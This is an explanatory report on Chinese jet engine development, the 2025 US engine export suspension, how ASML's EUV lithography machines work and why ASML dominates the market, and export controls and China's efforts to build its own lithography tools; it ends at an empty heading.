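China's first serious attempt at a modern jet engine began in 1975, when Rolls-Royce agreed to sell a state company in Xian a licence to build the Spey, the engine of Britain's Phantom fighters. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that the company received advanced machine tools, testing equipment and short training courses in Britain for 400 engineers and workers. But the company agreed to assemble only ten engines, six of them from Rolls-Royce kits, and planned to take samples apart and copy them.

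Rolls-Royce sent experts to Xian, but their hosts did not let them into the production plant. Chinese engineers came to their hotels instead and asked questions. The baffled visitors told their hosts that the way to master an engine was to manufacture it in series. The copying failed. In 1980 the Chinese side proposed developing a new version together, but Rolls-Royce saw no market for it. The two companies did not start working closely until the late 1990s, beginning with a joint factory for engine parts in 1996. The original plan had been for about ten years, but China did not certify its version of the Spey, the WS-9, until 2003. Cheung and colleagues date regular production to the late 2000s, while Holderness and colleagues date the first domestically made engines from the line to 2013.

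The Spey best shows what happens when a licensee does not practise. China's effort was too weak to prove that tacit knowledge prevents copying even when the owner is willing to teach. Nuclear weapons and missiles took priority for money and talent, the Cultural Revolution had disrupted the industry, and military budgets fell sharply in the 1980s. Cheung and colleagues report that one of China's main fighter engines of the period received 150 million yuan over twenty years, about 5 percent of what a comparable Western programme cost.

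### Russian engines and the WS-10

The Soviet Union had refused for decades to sell China weapons. After its collapse, the Russian engine industry needed money, and in 1992 the two governments signed an agreement on military technology. According to Holderness and colleagues, Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter, supplied whole assembly lines and sent advisers to work in Chinese factories. China's purchases of the fighter's engine, the AL-31F, rose from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011. This time China put the imported engines straight into service while it negotiated for the technology, so its air force did not have to wait for Chinese engineers to master it.

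Meanwhile, Chinese engineers reverse-engineered technology from the Su-27 as the basis for a Chinese engine of similar size, the WS-10. In 2019 an executive responsible for intellectual property at Rostec, the Russian state arms group, publicly complained about the copying, but Russia could do little else. When Russia refused China the naval Su-33, China bought a prototype from Ukraine and used it to develop the J-15 carrier fighter, as Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026) recounts. A supplier has a weak chokepoint at best if it needs the revenue and its former partners hold copies of its designs.

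Foreign engineers were another source of know-how. Holderness and colleagues describe one American conviction for stealing secrets about turbine seals, and a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to get Western aerospace staff to come and talk to Chinese engineers. They saw little sign that the stolen material had helped, because Chinese firms lacked the experience to fit it into their own production. This agrees with Gilli and Gilli's argument about stolen blueprints. They also noted that China still imported its most complex machine tools from countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy, so even a Chinese-made engine depended on foreign equipment.

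Even so, the WS-10 became good enough for fighters. In September 2021, *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter jet* (Yeo, 2021) reported that two J-20 stealth fighters at the Zhuhai air show had Chinese engines. A version of the WS-10 later became the standard engine for new J-20s.

Air forces can tolerate a short engine life partly because they fly each aircraft so little. If, for example, a fighter flew 200 hours a year and an airliner 3,000, an engine with a 1,500-hour life would last seven and a half years in the fighter and six months in the airliner.

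### Fighter engines in December 2026

By December 2026 Chinese engines had replaced Russian ones in most of the fighter types that China was still developing. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *編號「040081」殲-15T現身珠海 陸自產「海太行」發動機曝光* (2026) lists the J-10C, the J-16 and some J-20s as long-standing users of the WS-10. The newest addition was the J-15T, a catapult-launched carrier fighter, which appeared at Zhuhai that month in service colours with a naval WS-10. Earlier J-15s mostly had Russian engines. Salt spray and violent landings are hard on a carrier fighter's engine. Observers guessed from the aircraft's serial number that China had built more than eighty J-15Ts, though 愛傳媒 cautions that a serial number is not proof.

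Russia is still pursuing the business. It planned to bring an updated AL-31FN, the version for China's J-10, to the same show, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия покажет обновленный АЛ-31ФН для китайского «Цзянь-10»* (2026). Older aircraft with Russian engines will need parts and replacements for years.

The WS-15, a more powerful engine for the J-20, is further behind. Work on it started in the late 1990s, and a Chinese expert said it first flew on a J-20 in 2022. Its designers want about 40,000 pounds of thrust, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the best WS-10s, so that the fighter can cruise above the speed of sound without burning extra fuel in its exhaust. The upgraded J-20As that rehearsed at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s. Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, thinks the WS-15 may have problems or need more development, or the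 air force may consider the latest WS-10 powerful enough. The number of WS-15s in service is unclear.

Chinese state media are more optimistic. In *我国自研天山军用发动机亮相 硬核科技引领航发新台阶* (2026), 北青网, the website of the official *Beijing Youth Daily*, announced a new high-thrust engine called Tianshan. It said that the engine had single-crystal blades and "internationally advanced" performance, and that advanced Chinese fighters already used it, but it named no aircraft and did not connect the engine with the WS-15. *国产9000公斤级涡扇发动机亮相中国航展* (2026), from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, presented a new medium-sized military engine with 8,000 to 10,000 kilograms of thrust. Li Jiarong said in the state-owned *China Daily* that China is close to world standards in some areas of single-crystal alloys. It is easy to believe that the engines exist, since visitors could see them at Zhuhai, but none of these reports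 gives an engine's life between overhauls or its failure rate, which a buyer would want to know first.

### The CJ-1000A and the C919

In civil aviation, by contrast, China can design and assemble a modern airliner but depends on foreign engines. In *Richard Aboulafia Testimony*, the industry analyst Aboulafia (2025) told a US congressional commission that Comac had joined Airbus and Boeing in the "club" of large-jetliner makers. Comac's C919 first flew in 2017 and has carried passengers since May 2023. It has two LEAP-1C engines from CFM, while the C909 has GE engines, and neither aircraft has an alternative.

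The Chinese replacement for the LEAP-1C is the CJ-1000A. A photograph published by Air Data News shows that it had flown under the wing of a large Chinese military transport before the 2025 suspension. At the end of November 2026, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed people in the industry, that the engine had passed most of its certification tests and should get Chinese approval in 2027 or 2028. Flight tests on the C919 come after approval. 于, who relayed the report in Chinese, says the engine is meant to produce 13.5 tonnes of thrust and use 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C. Beating an established engine at the first attempt would be remarkable, and airlines can check the fuel figure only once they fly the engine on their own routes.

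Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern base, told the newspaper that the CJ-1000A was not meant to replace imported engines altogether. He believed China needed its own engine for reasons that went far beyond commerce. Having a domestic engine is a much easier goal than winning customers from CFM, because an engine that burns more fuel and needs more repairs than the LEAP-1C could still meet it.

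### The 2025 suspension

The United States used China's dependence on its engine technology in the spring of 2025. On 29 May, *US Halts Exports of Some Jet Engine Tech to China, NYT Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) cited a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department had suspended some licences for sales to Comac. The department told Reuters that it had "suspended existing export licenses" in some cases while it reviewed exports of strategic significance to China, according to *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker COMAC, New York Times reports* (Daily Mirror). GE had held a licence to sell engines for the C919 since 2014. The plane's LEAP-1C engine is half French, but the American half was enough to give Washington control over its sale.

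Chen and Flottau, in *U.S. Suspends Some Aerospace Technology Exports To China*, wrote that the suspension appeared to be a response to China's restrictions on exports of critical minerals. The suspension ended within six weeks. On 8 July, De Alba (2025) reported in *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China’s COMAC*, citing Reuters, that the American government had told GE it could resume shipments. China had made concessions on rare earths, and the United States was approving other exports at the same time.

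The timing fits an exchange of engines for minerals, but it is impossible to say how much the engines contributed, because both governments were relaxing several measures together. The suspension also looks less like a demonstration of strength because China had restricted the minerals first, and the United States was trying to restore the supply.

The US suspension of engine sales did little damage to the C919. Airlines were flying 18 C919s when it began, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker Comac* (2025), and Comac had delivered 37 by July 2026. At that pace, six weeks without engines would have delayed about two aircraft. The suspension did not prompt the CJ-1000A engine programme, which was already well advanced, but it gave the programme's supporters a new argument, and 于 cites the uncertain supply as a reason why a Chinese engine matters.

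### Dependence, the cost of a cut-off and the time to substitute

Russia has almost no leverage left over new Chinese fighters. If it stopped selling fighter engines to China, production of the types that already use the WS-10 would continue, though older aircraft would gradually run short of parts.

Suppose a cut-off of engines for new C919s began in January 2027, when Comac had six months of engines in stock. If the CJ-1000A won approval at the end of 2027, and testing it on the C919 and starting production took another two years, substitution would take 36 months. Comac has been delivering about 1.4 aircraft a month, worth 0.14 billion dollars at an assumed 100 million each. The earlier formula then gives a rough loss of 0.14 × (36 − 6), or about 4.2 billion dollars, which China could bear. If Comac raised its output to five a month before the cut-off, the loss would be 15 billion. The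 C919's commercial success would therefore strengthen American leverage until the Chinese engine was ready in volume.

A ban on spare parts and servicing would reach much further. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *国产航发CJ-1000A进入适航收官 国产替代加速打开产业链空间* (2026) puts the share of flights on Chinese-built airliners at only 4.5 percent, and even those airliners have foreign engines. Almost every airline flight in China depends on engines from a handful of Western companies. The harm would build up slowly, as engines came due for overhaul. Russian airlines lost official support for their Airbus and Boeing jets in 2022 and kept most of them flying with parts from third countries and from grounded aircraft. China could do some of the same, and the engine makers would lose decades of service income in one of their largest markets. But the CJ-1000A would help little directly, because no Airbus or Boeing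 jet is approved to fly with it. To replace those aircraft, China would have to build thousands of C919s.

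## EUV lithography: how the machine works and why one firm makes it

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of these machines, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. ASML did not invent the technique, and it buys most of the parts from suppliers.

### Printing a chip with light

Chipmakers build chips layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, they coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it from a master called a mask. They then develop the resist, etch away the material it no longer covers, strip off the remaining resist and start the next layer. A wafer can go through hundreds of steps over six months.

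Light spreads out as it passes through an optical system, so lines that are too close together blur into each other. The smallest feature a machine can print follows the Rayleigh criterion:

**smallest feature = k1 × λ / NA**

Here λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the resist and the way the light strikes the mask, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

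The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light of 193 nm. A column of lenses more than 1.2 metres tall, described in ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, focuses the light through a thin layer of water on the wafer. This "immersion" raises the NA to 1.35; without water it could not exceed 1. With a k1 of 0.28, the smallest feature is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm.

A standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nm. With a k1 of 0.3, it can print features of 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm. ASML's newest machines, called High NA, have an NA of 0.55, which reduces the feature size to about 7 nm.

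DUV machines can get below 40 nm by multiple patterning, in which the chipmaker splits one layer into two or more exposures with interleaved lines. Each extra exposure needs its own mask and processing steps, and must line up almost perfectly with the one before. EUV avoids much of that work on the most intricate layers, while DUV still prints most layers. Multiple patterning is therefore a good enough substitute for EUV on some chips, though it costs more and causes more defects.

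Electron beams can draw even finer lines without a mask. But they trace the pattern point by point, which makes them far too slow for mass production, according to *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* from the Washington think tank CSIS. They are useful for research and for making masks.

### Turning tin into light

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. According to ASML, a generator shoots out 50,000 droplets a second at 70 metres per second, so they are 1.4 millimetres apart. Each droplet is about 20 micrometres wide and has to arrive within a few micrometres of the right spot. A typical fault is a partly blocked nozzle, which sends droplets off course. ASML gets the droplet generator from the United States.

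A carbon dioxide laser made by the German company TRUMPF then hits each droplet twice. A weak pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, which gives the second pulse a larger target. The second pulse heats the tin to several hundred thousand degrees and turns it into plasma, a gas of electrons and charged atoms. Tin atoms that have lost between eight and fourteen electrons emit strongly around 13.5 nm. If the laser hits a droplet off centre, the wafer gets less light and the source fills with debris.

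*Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, an online reference work, puts the laser's average power at roughly 20 kilowatts, of which only about 5 percent becomes useful EUV light. That is about 1 kilowatt, but less leaves the source because the first mirror cannot collect and reflect all of it.

Scientists discuss all this openly. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) lists the laser and droplet properties that affect the output. *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022) reports simulations in which a laser wavelength near 4 micrometres, less than half that of the carbon dioxide laser, converted the most energy into EUV light. But as with the TEA laser, people cannot learn from such papers how to keep a source running in a factory.

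The first mirror, the collector, is made by the German optics company Zeiss. It is curved like the inside of a headlight and directs the light into the rest of the machine. At the droplet size and rate above, about 125 grams of tin pass through the chamber each day, and a film a few nanometres thick is enough to spoil the collector's reflection. The Dutch technology journalist Paul van Gerven calls this debris one of the light source's two main challenges, along with producing enough power. ASML protects the collector with a curtain of hydrogen, which also turns some of the tin into a gas that pumps can remove. The collector still gets dirty eventually, and engineers have to replace it.

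### Mirrors, mask and wafer stage

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the light's whole path to the wafer in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A single surface reflects hardly any EUV light, so each mirror has more than 100 very thin layers, mainly of molybdenum and silicon, whose weak reflections reinforce one another. According to *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020), this works only within about 2 percent of the chosen wavelength. The machine therefore wastes the rest of the plasma's light.

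Zeiss makes these mirrors too. The largest are a metre across and smooth to within tens of picometres (trillionths of a metre). If one were enlarged to a thousand kilometres across, its bumps would be a few hundredths of a millimetre high. Each mirror must also stay within a nanometre of its correct position. Heat is the usual problem, because the mirrors absorb part of the light, warm up and change shape. Small actuators have to correct the distortion during exposure. In the vacuum, many ordinary materials also release gases that contaminate the mirrors.

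The mask is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern laid over it in a material that absorbs EUV light. The optics shrink this pattern to a quarter of its size, but a flaw a few tens of nanometres wide can still show up on the wafer, repeated on every chip. Flaws buried under the reflecting layers are especially hard to find and repair. ASML does not sell the masks. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make most of the mask blanks, and chipmakers or specialised firms add the patterns.

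The wafer sits on a stage that moves it under the light. ASML's main EUV model, the NXE:3800E, processes 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. In that time the stage has to position about a hundred separate areas for exposure, with each new layer aligned to earlier ones to within about a nanometre. *The High-NA EUV Lithography* (Lo Magro, 2026) describes stages that float on magnetic fields while lasers measure their position to within picometres. Magnets are a vulnerable input for ASML, which began preparing in early 2024 for Chinese restrictions on rare earths.

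Heat and vibration are the main causes of misalignment. A silicon wafer 300 millimetres across grows by 0.8 nanometres when it warms by a thousandth of a degree, which uses up most of the tolerance.

Sensors map each wafer before exposure. Other instruments measure the printed pattern afterwards, and software uses the results to adjust the settings for later exposures, chip by chip. ASML makes much of this equipment, competing with the American companies KLA and Applied Materials. Errors that grow slowly are the most dangerous, because a factory may process thousands of wafers before detecting them.

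### What happens when the mirrors are slightly worse

Suppose the light bounces off eleven surfaces between the source and the wafer, counting the mask, and each reflects 70 percent of it. The share that reaches the wafer is:

**0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.020, or 2 percent**

If each surface reflected 65 percent instead, the share would be 0.65¹¹, or less than 0.9 percent. A shortfall of five percentage points at every surface would therefore reduce the light by more than half, while the same shortfall at only one of the eleven would reduce it by about 7 percent.

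The makers of other parts then have to compensate for the lost light. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* estimates that ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. Good mirrors would pass about 12 watts of that to the wafer, and the worse ones about 5. To make up the difference, the source would have to deliver almost 1,360 watts. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025 but has not yet put it into production machines. A stronger source would also need more laser power, heat the mirrors more and probably leave more tin on the collector.

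The stage could instead move more slowly to expose each area for longer. If exposure normally took 10 of the 16 seconds per wafer, it would take almost 23 seconds with the weaker light, cutting output from 220 wafers an hour to about 124. A more sensitive resist would avoid the delay, but it would form the pattern from fewer particles of light, and random variation would make the lines' edges rougher.

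Systems integration means making many demanding parts work together to specification, and here it consists largely of trade-offs between those parts. ASML can ask Zeiss for a better mirror, TRUMPF for a stronger laser or its own engineers for a faster stage, and it can tell from records of machines in daily use which change would help most. If a newcomer's mirrors, light source and stage were all slightly inferior, the shortfalls would multiply. For example, if each of the three reached 80 percent of the required performance, and output depended on their product, the machine would reach only 51 percent.

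### How ASML came to be alone

Scientists in the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States did much of the early research. *Making EUV*, a company history (Hofman, 2022), traces the mirrors to work in Russia in the 1970s. In the mid-1980s Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first EUV images. His audience at a Japanese conference in 1986 was highly sceptical, and an American researcher, Andrew Hawryluk, met similar scepticism soon afterwards. But a manager at Bell Labs heard of Hawryluk's work and persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund EUV research at the national laboratories.

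That money would not last, so the laboratories needed industrial backers. Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which paid the laboratories to develop the technology further. ASML started its own programme in 1997, set up a European consortium with Zeiss and others in 1998, and began working with the American consortium in 1999.

Japan's Nikon and Canon led the lithography market at the time. The American government let ASML into the partnership but kept the two Japanese firms out, and they worked on EUV through Japanese programmes instead. Nikon built research machines in the late 2000s but never built a commercial one, and it concentrated on immersion DUV. Canon also gave up EUV and later backed nanoimprint, which presses the pattern into the resist with a stamp.

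Exclusion from the American research put both companies at a disadvantage, but it probably wasn't the only reason they left. Both made their own optics and had decades of experience, and Japan had produced the first images. They were also losing DUV sales to ASML, so they had less money for a project whose completion date kept moving. Both still compete with ASML in DUV, although Tom's Hardware puts ASML's share of immersion machines at 98.7 percent.

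ASML had used Zeiss optics in its machines since the late 1980s, and Zeiss solved the mirror problem sooner than expected. The light source took much longer. ASML tried several potential suppliers before choosing Cymer of San Diego. The first prototypes went to research centres in Belgium and New York State in 2006, and Samsung received a pre-production machine in 2010, but their light sources were too weak for a factory to use them profitably. Customers publicly complained that ASML had missed its promised targets.

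In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to help pay for five years of ASML's research in return for shares. The following year ASML bought Cymer, which gave it direct control of the light source, the part that was delaying the rest of the machine. Cymer's engineers eventually reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had started ASML's EUV programme, admitted he had once predicted volume production for 2006.

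13 years passed between the first prototypes and the first products, even though ASML had the support of American research, the best optics supplier and its three biggest customers. A newcomer could avoid some of the ideas that failed. But chipmakers also had to develop masks, resists and design software for EUV, and they would have to redo some of that work for a new machine that behaved differently.

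### Why the market supports one maker

ASML booked sales of only 48 EUV machines in 2025, 44 standard and four High NA, up from 44 in total the year before. It does not publish a price list, but its revenue from High NA machines rose by about €0.7 billion when the number sold increased from two to four, which suggests a price of around €350 million each. Estimates for the standard machine are generally above €200 million.

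In 2025 ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development across all its products. A second EUV maker would have to match the EUV part of that spending while sharing the customers. Suppose each maker must spend €2 billion a year on research to keep up, and earns €100 million per machine before that expense. A single firm selling 48 machines a year would earn €4.8 billion before research and €2.8 billion after it. Two firms selling 24 each would earn €0.4 billion apiece after research. If competition then cut the price by €20 million per machine, both would lose money.

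The newcomer would also have spent heavily for years before its first sale. If it had spent €10 billion, recovering that at €0.4 billion a year would take 25 years, even without a price war. All these figures except the number of machines are invented, but they illustrate why a second maker would probably need government backing.

A larger market would also change the result. If demand doubled to 96 machines, two equal firms could accept the lower price and still make more than €1.8 billion each. Demand is growing fast because of AI. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that the company's planned capacity falls short of what customers want in 2027 and 2028. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that those plans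 already included a 30 percent increase in 2027 and possibly another 30 percent in 2028.

ASML cannot increase production on its own, because each machine contains about 100,000 parts and many come from other companies. About 900 suppliers provide parts for ASML's products, and bought-in items make up roughly 80 percent of the bill of materials. Hofman reports that when ASML was trying to go from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60 in 2022, the hardest part was getting suppliers to expand.

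Many parts of an EUV machine have only one supplier. Zeiss alone supplies the optics, under an exclusive arrangement, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can make. ASML says it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped deliveries for a long period. The arrangement also protects ASML, because a rival would have to find or create another optics maker of that quality. Zeiss has no other EUV customer, so neither company can easily use its position against the other.

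Because the modules come from several countries, governments other than the Dutch one can also claim a say over the finished machine. The United States, for example, supplies the droplet generator, sensors and mask-handling equipment, which gives it a basis for export rules.

ASML's lead does not depend entirely on long-serving staff. Just over half of its more than 44,000 employees have worked there for less than five years. The company warns investors that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and that more complex products take longer to learn, but it can evidently train many engineers.

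### Servicing and spare parts

A chip factory runs its lithography machines day and night, so it loses 5,280 wafer exposures for each day an NXE:3800E is idle. TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, written before the first such phones appeared, described uptime as rising towards 90 percent. At that level, a machine would still be out of action for more than five weeks a year. ASML has around 10,000 customer-support employees to keep machines running. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales.

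Some of this work involves replacing parts that wear out or get dirty, such as collectors and droplet generators. Engineers also have to realign optics, recalibrate sensors and trace faults that may start in one module and appear in another. ASML can compare a fault with records from similar machines around the world, while a customer has only its own records. ASML also upgrades installed machines. It brought NXE:3800Es already in factories up to their full speed of 220 wafers an hour.

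A chipmaker that lost this support would keep its machines, but output would fall as parts ran out and small errors accumulated. Nobody outside the industry knows how quickly this would happen. EUV machines would probably deteriorate sooner than DUV ones, because they use up specialised parts that no other company makes. Servicing therefore gives ASML the same lasting leverage over chipmakers that it gives engine makers over airlines.

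Older machines are easier to keep running without ASML's help. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The company acknowledges that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire someone else. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories already use outside engineers and grey-market parts on older ASML machines.

Even ASML can lose the knowledge needed to maintain its own products. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, introduced in the early 1990s, still work, but suppliers have stopped supporting some components and experienced engineers are retiring. To keep the machines in service until at least 2035, ASML has had to recover old documentation, redesign electronics and reverse-engineer parts. The Americans who tried to remake Fogbank had a similar problem, but ASML began this work while it still had thousands of working machines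 to examine.

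## Lithography export controls and China's attempt to replace ASML

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it has sold Chinese chipmakers hundreds of DUV machines, which they use to print China's most advanced chips. Since 2019 the Netherlands, the United States and Japan have restricted more and more of this trade, while China has tried to build both kinds of machine itself.

### The rules from 2019 to 2024

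SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine in 2018. ASML's export licence for it expired in 2019, and after US lobbying the Dutch government did not renew it. No Chinese factory was using EUV at the time, so the refusal did not halt any production.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of American equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and barred Americans from supporting those factories without a licence. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but European and Japanese companies could still sell most of their machines there. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines in September. That October the United States extended its rules to two older immersion models bound for advanced Chinese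 factories, because they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over licensing those models in September 2024.

Chinese chipmakers bought heavily while they were still allowed to. According to Tom's Hardware, China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and made up 41 percent of ASML's system sales. China's share fell to 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026, partly because ASML was selling more elsewhere. This buying fits Fishman's warning that tightening controls gradually gives the target time to adapt.

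### Making advanced chips without EUV

Chipmakers name each generation of chips after a length, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, but the names no longer correspond to any measurement. On a typical 7 nm chip, the closest wires are about 40 nm apart from centre to centre. An immersion DUV machine that prints lines 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps places their centres 80 nm apart, so the chipmaker needs multiple patterning to halve that distance.

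The simplest way to print lines closer together than one exposure allows is to interleave two exposures, but any misalignment between them makes some gaps too narrow and others too wide. Alternatively, the chipmaker can print a row of ridges, coat their sides with a thin film and dissolve the ridges, which leaves two lines for every ridge. Repeating the process gives four lines per ridge. Alignment matters less with this method because the film forms on the ridges. However, it always produces regular parallel lines, so the chipmaker needs further masks to cut them into circuits.

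The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with multiple patterning in 2018, before it used EUV in production, so the approach works. Intel relied on multiple patterning for its 10 nm process, which arrived years late. CSIS attributes China's 7 nm chips to ASML DUV machines that Chinese companies stockpiled before the restrictions. SMIC has since used the same machines for a newer process, which produces Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip.

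To see what this costs, suppose a chip has ten layers that EUV could print in one pass each, while DUV needs four passes for each. If every pass spoils 1 percent of the chips, the share that survives is:

**0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 with EUV, and 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 with DUV**

The wafer cost per good chip is then about 35 percent higher, even before counting the extra steps, which make the wafer itself more expensive. At 330 wafers an hour, the speed of ASML's best immersion machines, forty passes take 7.3 minutes per wafer. Ten passes on an EUV machine running at 220 wafers an hour take 2.7 minutes. The number of layers and the 1 percent are invented, but losses accumulate in this way.

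A company that cannot get EUV machines may be willing to pay more per chip, but it will find it harder to make enough chips. Each advanced wafer takes up DUV machines for longer, and China cannot freely buy more of the best DUV machines.

### The MATCH Act and the machines already in China

American legislators want to restrict these DUV machines and their maintenance further. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in April, would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. It would also ban servicing equipment at Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and at any factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei or three other named companies. Under the bill, servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

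Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to any of their exports that contained American content, however little. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors, argues that allied companies provide tools and servicing that American companies are barred from selling.

The bill counts a type of machine as a chokepoint if China and the other targeted countries cannot meet 75 percent of their demand with machines good enough that a foreign chipmaker would be indifferent between them and the market leader's. A Chinese machine could fall well short of that standard and still be good enough for a factory with no other supplier. Officials could therefore keep treating immersion DUV as a chokepoint after most of the leverage was gone.

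FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. That is a guess, since Chinese factories already use outside engineers and grey-market parts. Multiple patterning would probably suffer first, because it needs the most accurate alignment. A machine whose alignment had drifted by several nanometres might still make 28 nm chips long after it became useless for 7 nm ones.

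The MATCH Act is not yet law. In June, Representative Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a softer version that would give allies 240 days, replace automatic refusals with a presumption of refusal, and expire after five years. By early December, supporters were trying to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego had said the measure was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was on the way to Washington to argue against it.

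The Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders, which it called "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. JP Morgan estimates that the restrictions would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. ASML has more orders than it can fill and can survive that loss, but it would bear much of the cost of a policy chosen by the United States.

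### China's own DUV machines

In July 2026 Reuters, citing an anonymous source, reported that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has taken over teams from two other Chinese toolmakers, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies about 130 a year.

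Tom's Hardware reports that the new machine can print 28 nm chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multiple patterning. An earlier Yuliangsheng prototype resembled a model that ASML introduced in 2008. Many critical components still come from Japan, and late deliveries of parts limited output in 2026. The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT, which will test them on production lines before relying on them.

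JP Morgan analysts quoted by The Straits Times cautioned that building a few machines does not prove them fit for mass production. Chipmakers will judge them by their yield, overlay, throughput and reliability across thousands of wafers. Yield, the share of chips that work, depends on the whole factory, so a chipmaker has to run many wafers to find out how many defects the new machine causes.

Overlay is how accurately a machine aligns each layer with the ones below. ASML's best immersion machines are accurate to 2.5 nm. Aishengna has not published a figure, but in December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a simpler DUV machine with a specified overlay of 15 nm. An error of that size would ruin a pattern whose lines are 40 nm apart.

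Throughput is the number of wafers a machine processes in an hour, and reliability determines how many hours it runs. In *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says it is very difficult to keep such complex machines running round the clock for a whole year. Suppose a Chinese machine processed 150 wafers an hour and worked 60 percent of the time, for an average of 90 an hour, while an ASML machine processed 330 and worked 90 percent of the time, for an average of 297. Aishengna's 20 machines would then do the work of about six of ASML's.

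China has announced such machines before, but no chipmaker ever used the 28 nm immersion machine that SMEE presented in 2023. Aishengna's prospects look better because three large customers have agreed to try its product and may soon have no alternative. According to *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026), Huawei also backs critical suppliers and connects them with chipmakers. This gives the toolmakers some of the complementary assets that ASML built over decades.

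### The Shenzhen prototype

China's EUV project is much further behind. In December 2025 Reuters reported that researchers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype earlier that year. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and by the summer of 2026 it had apparently not exposed any wafers. The government wanted working chips by 2028. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

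Former ASML engineers, working under false names, built the prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. They used parts from older ASML systems and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Since 2019 China had been offering overseas chip specialists signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about 420,000 to 700,000 dollars). One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light-source technology. Reuters's sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without such people. Collins similarly found that laser builders needed help from someone with a working laser. But the prototype trails ASML's machines, mainly because the recruits could not supply optics as good as Zeiss's.

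In June 2026 the US commerce secretary was reportedly worried that ASML's EUV technology had reached China. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) recounts that ASML denied shipping any EUV machine there, or any component made specifically for one. The denial and the Reuters report can both be true, because someone else may have resold the parts.

### How far the light sources have to go

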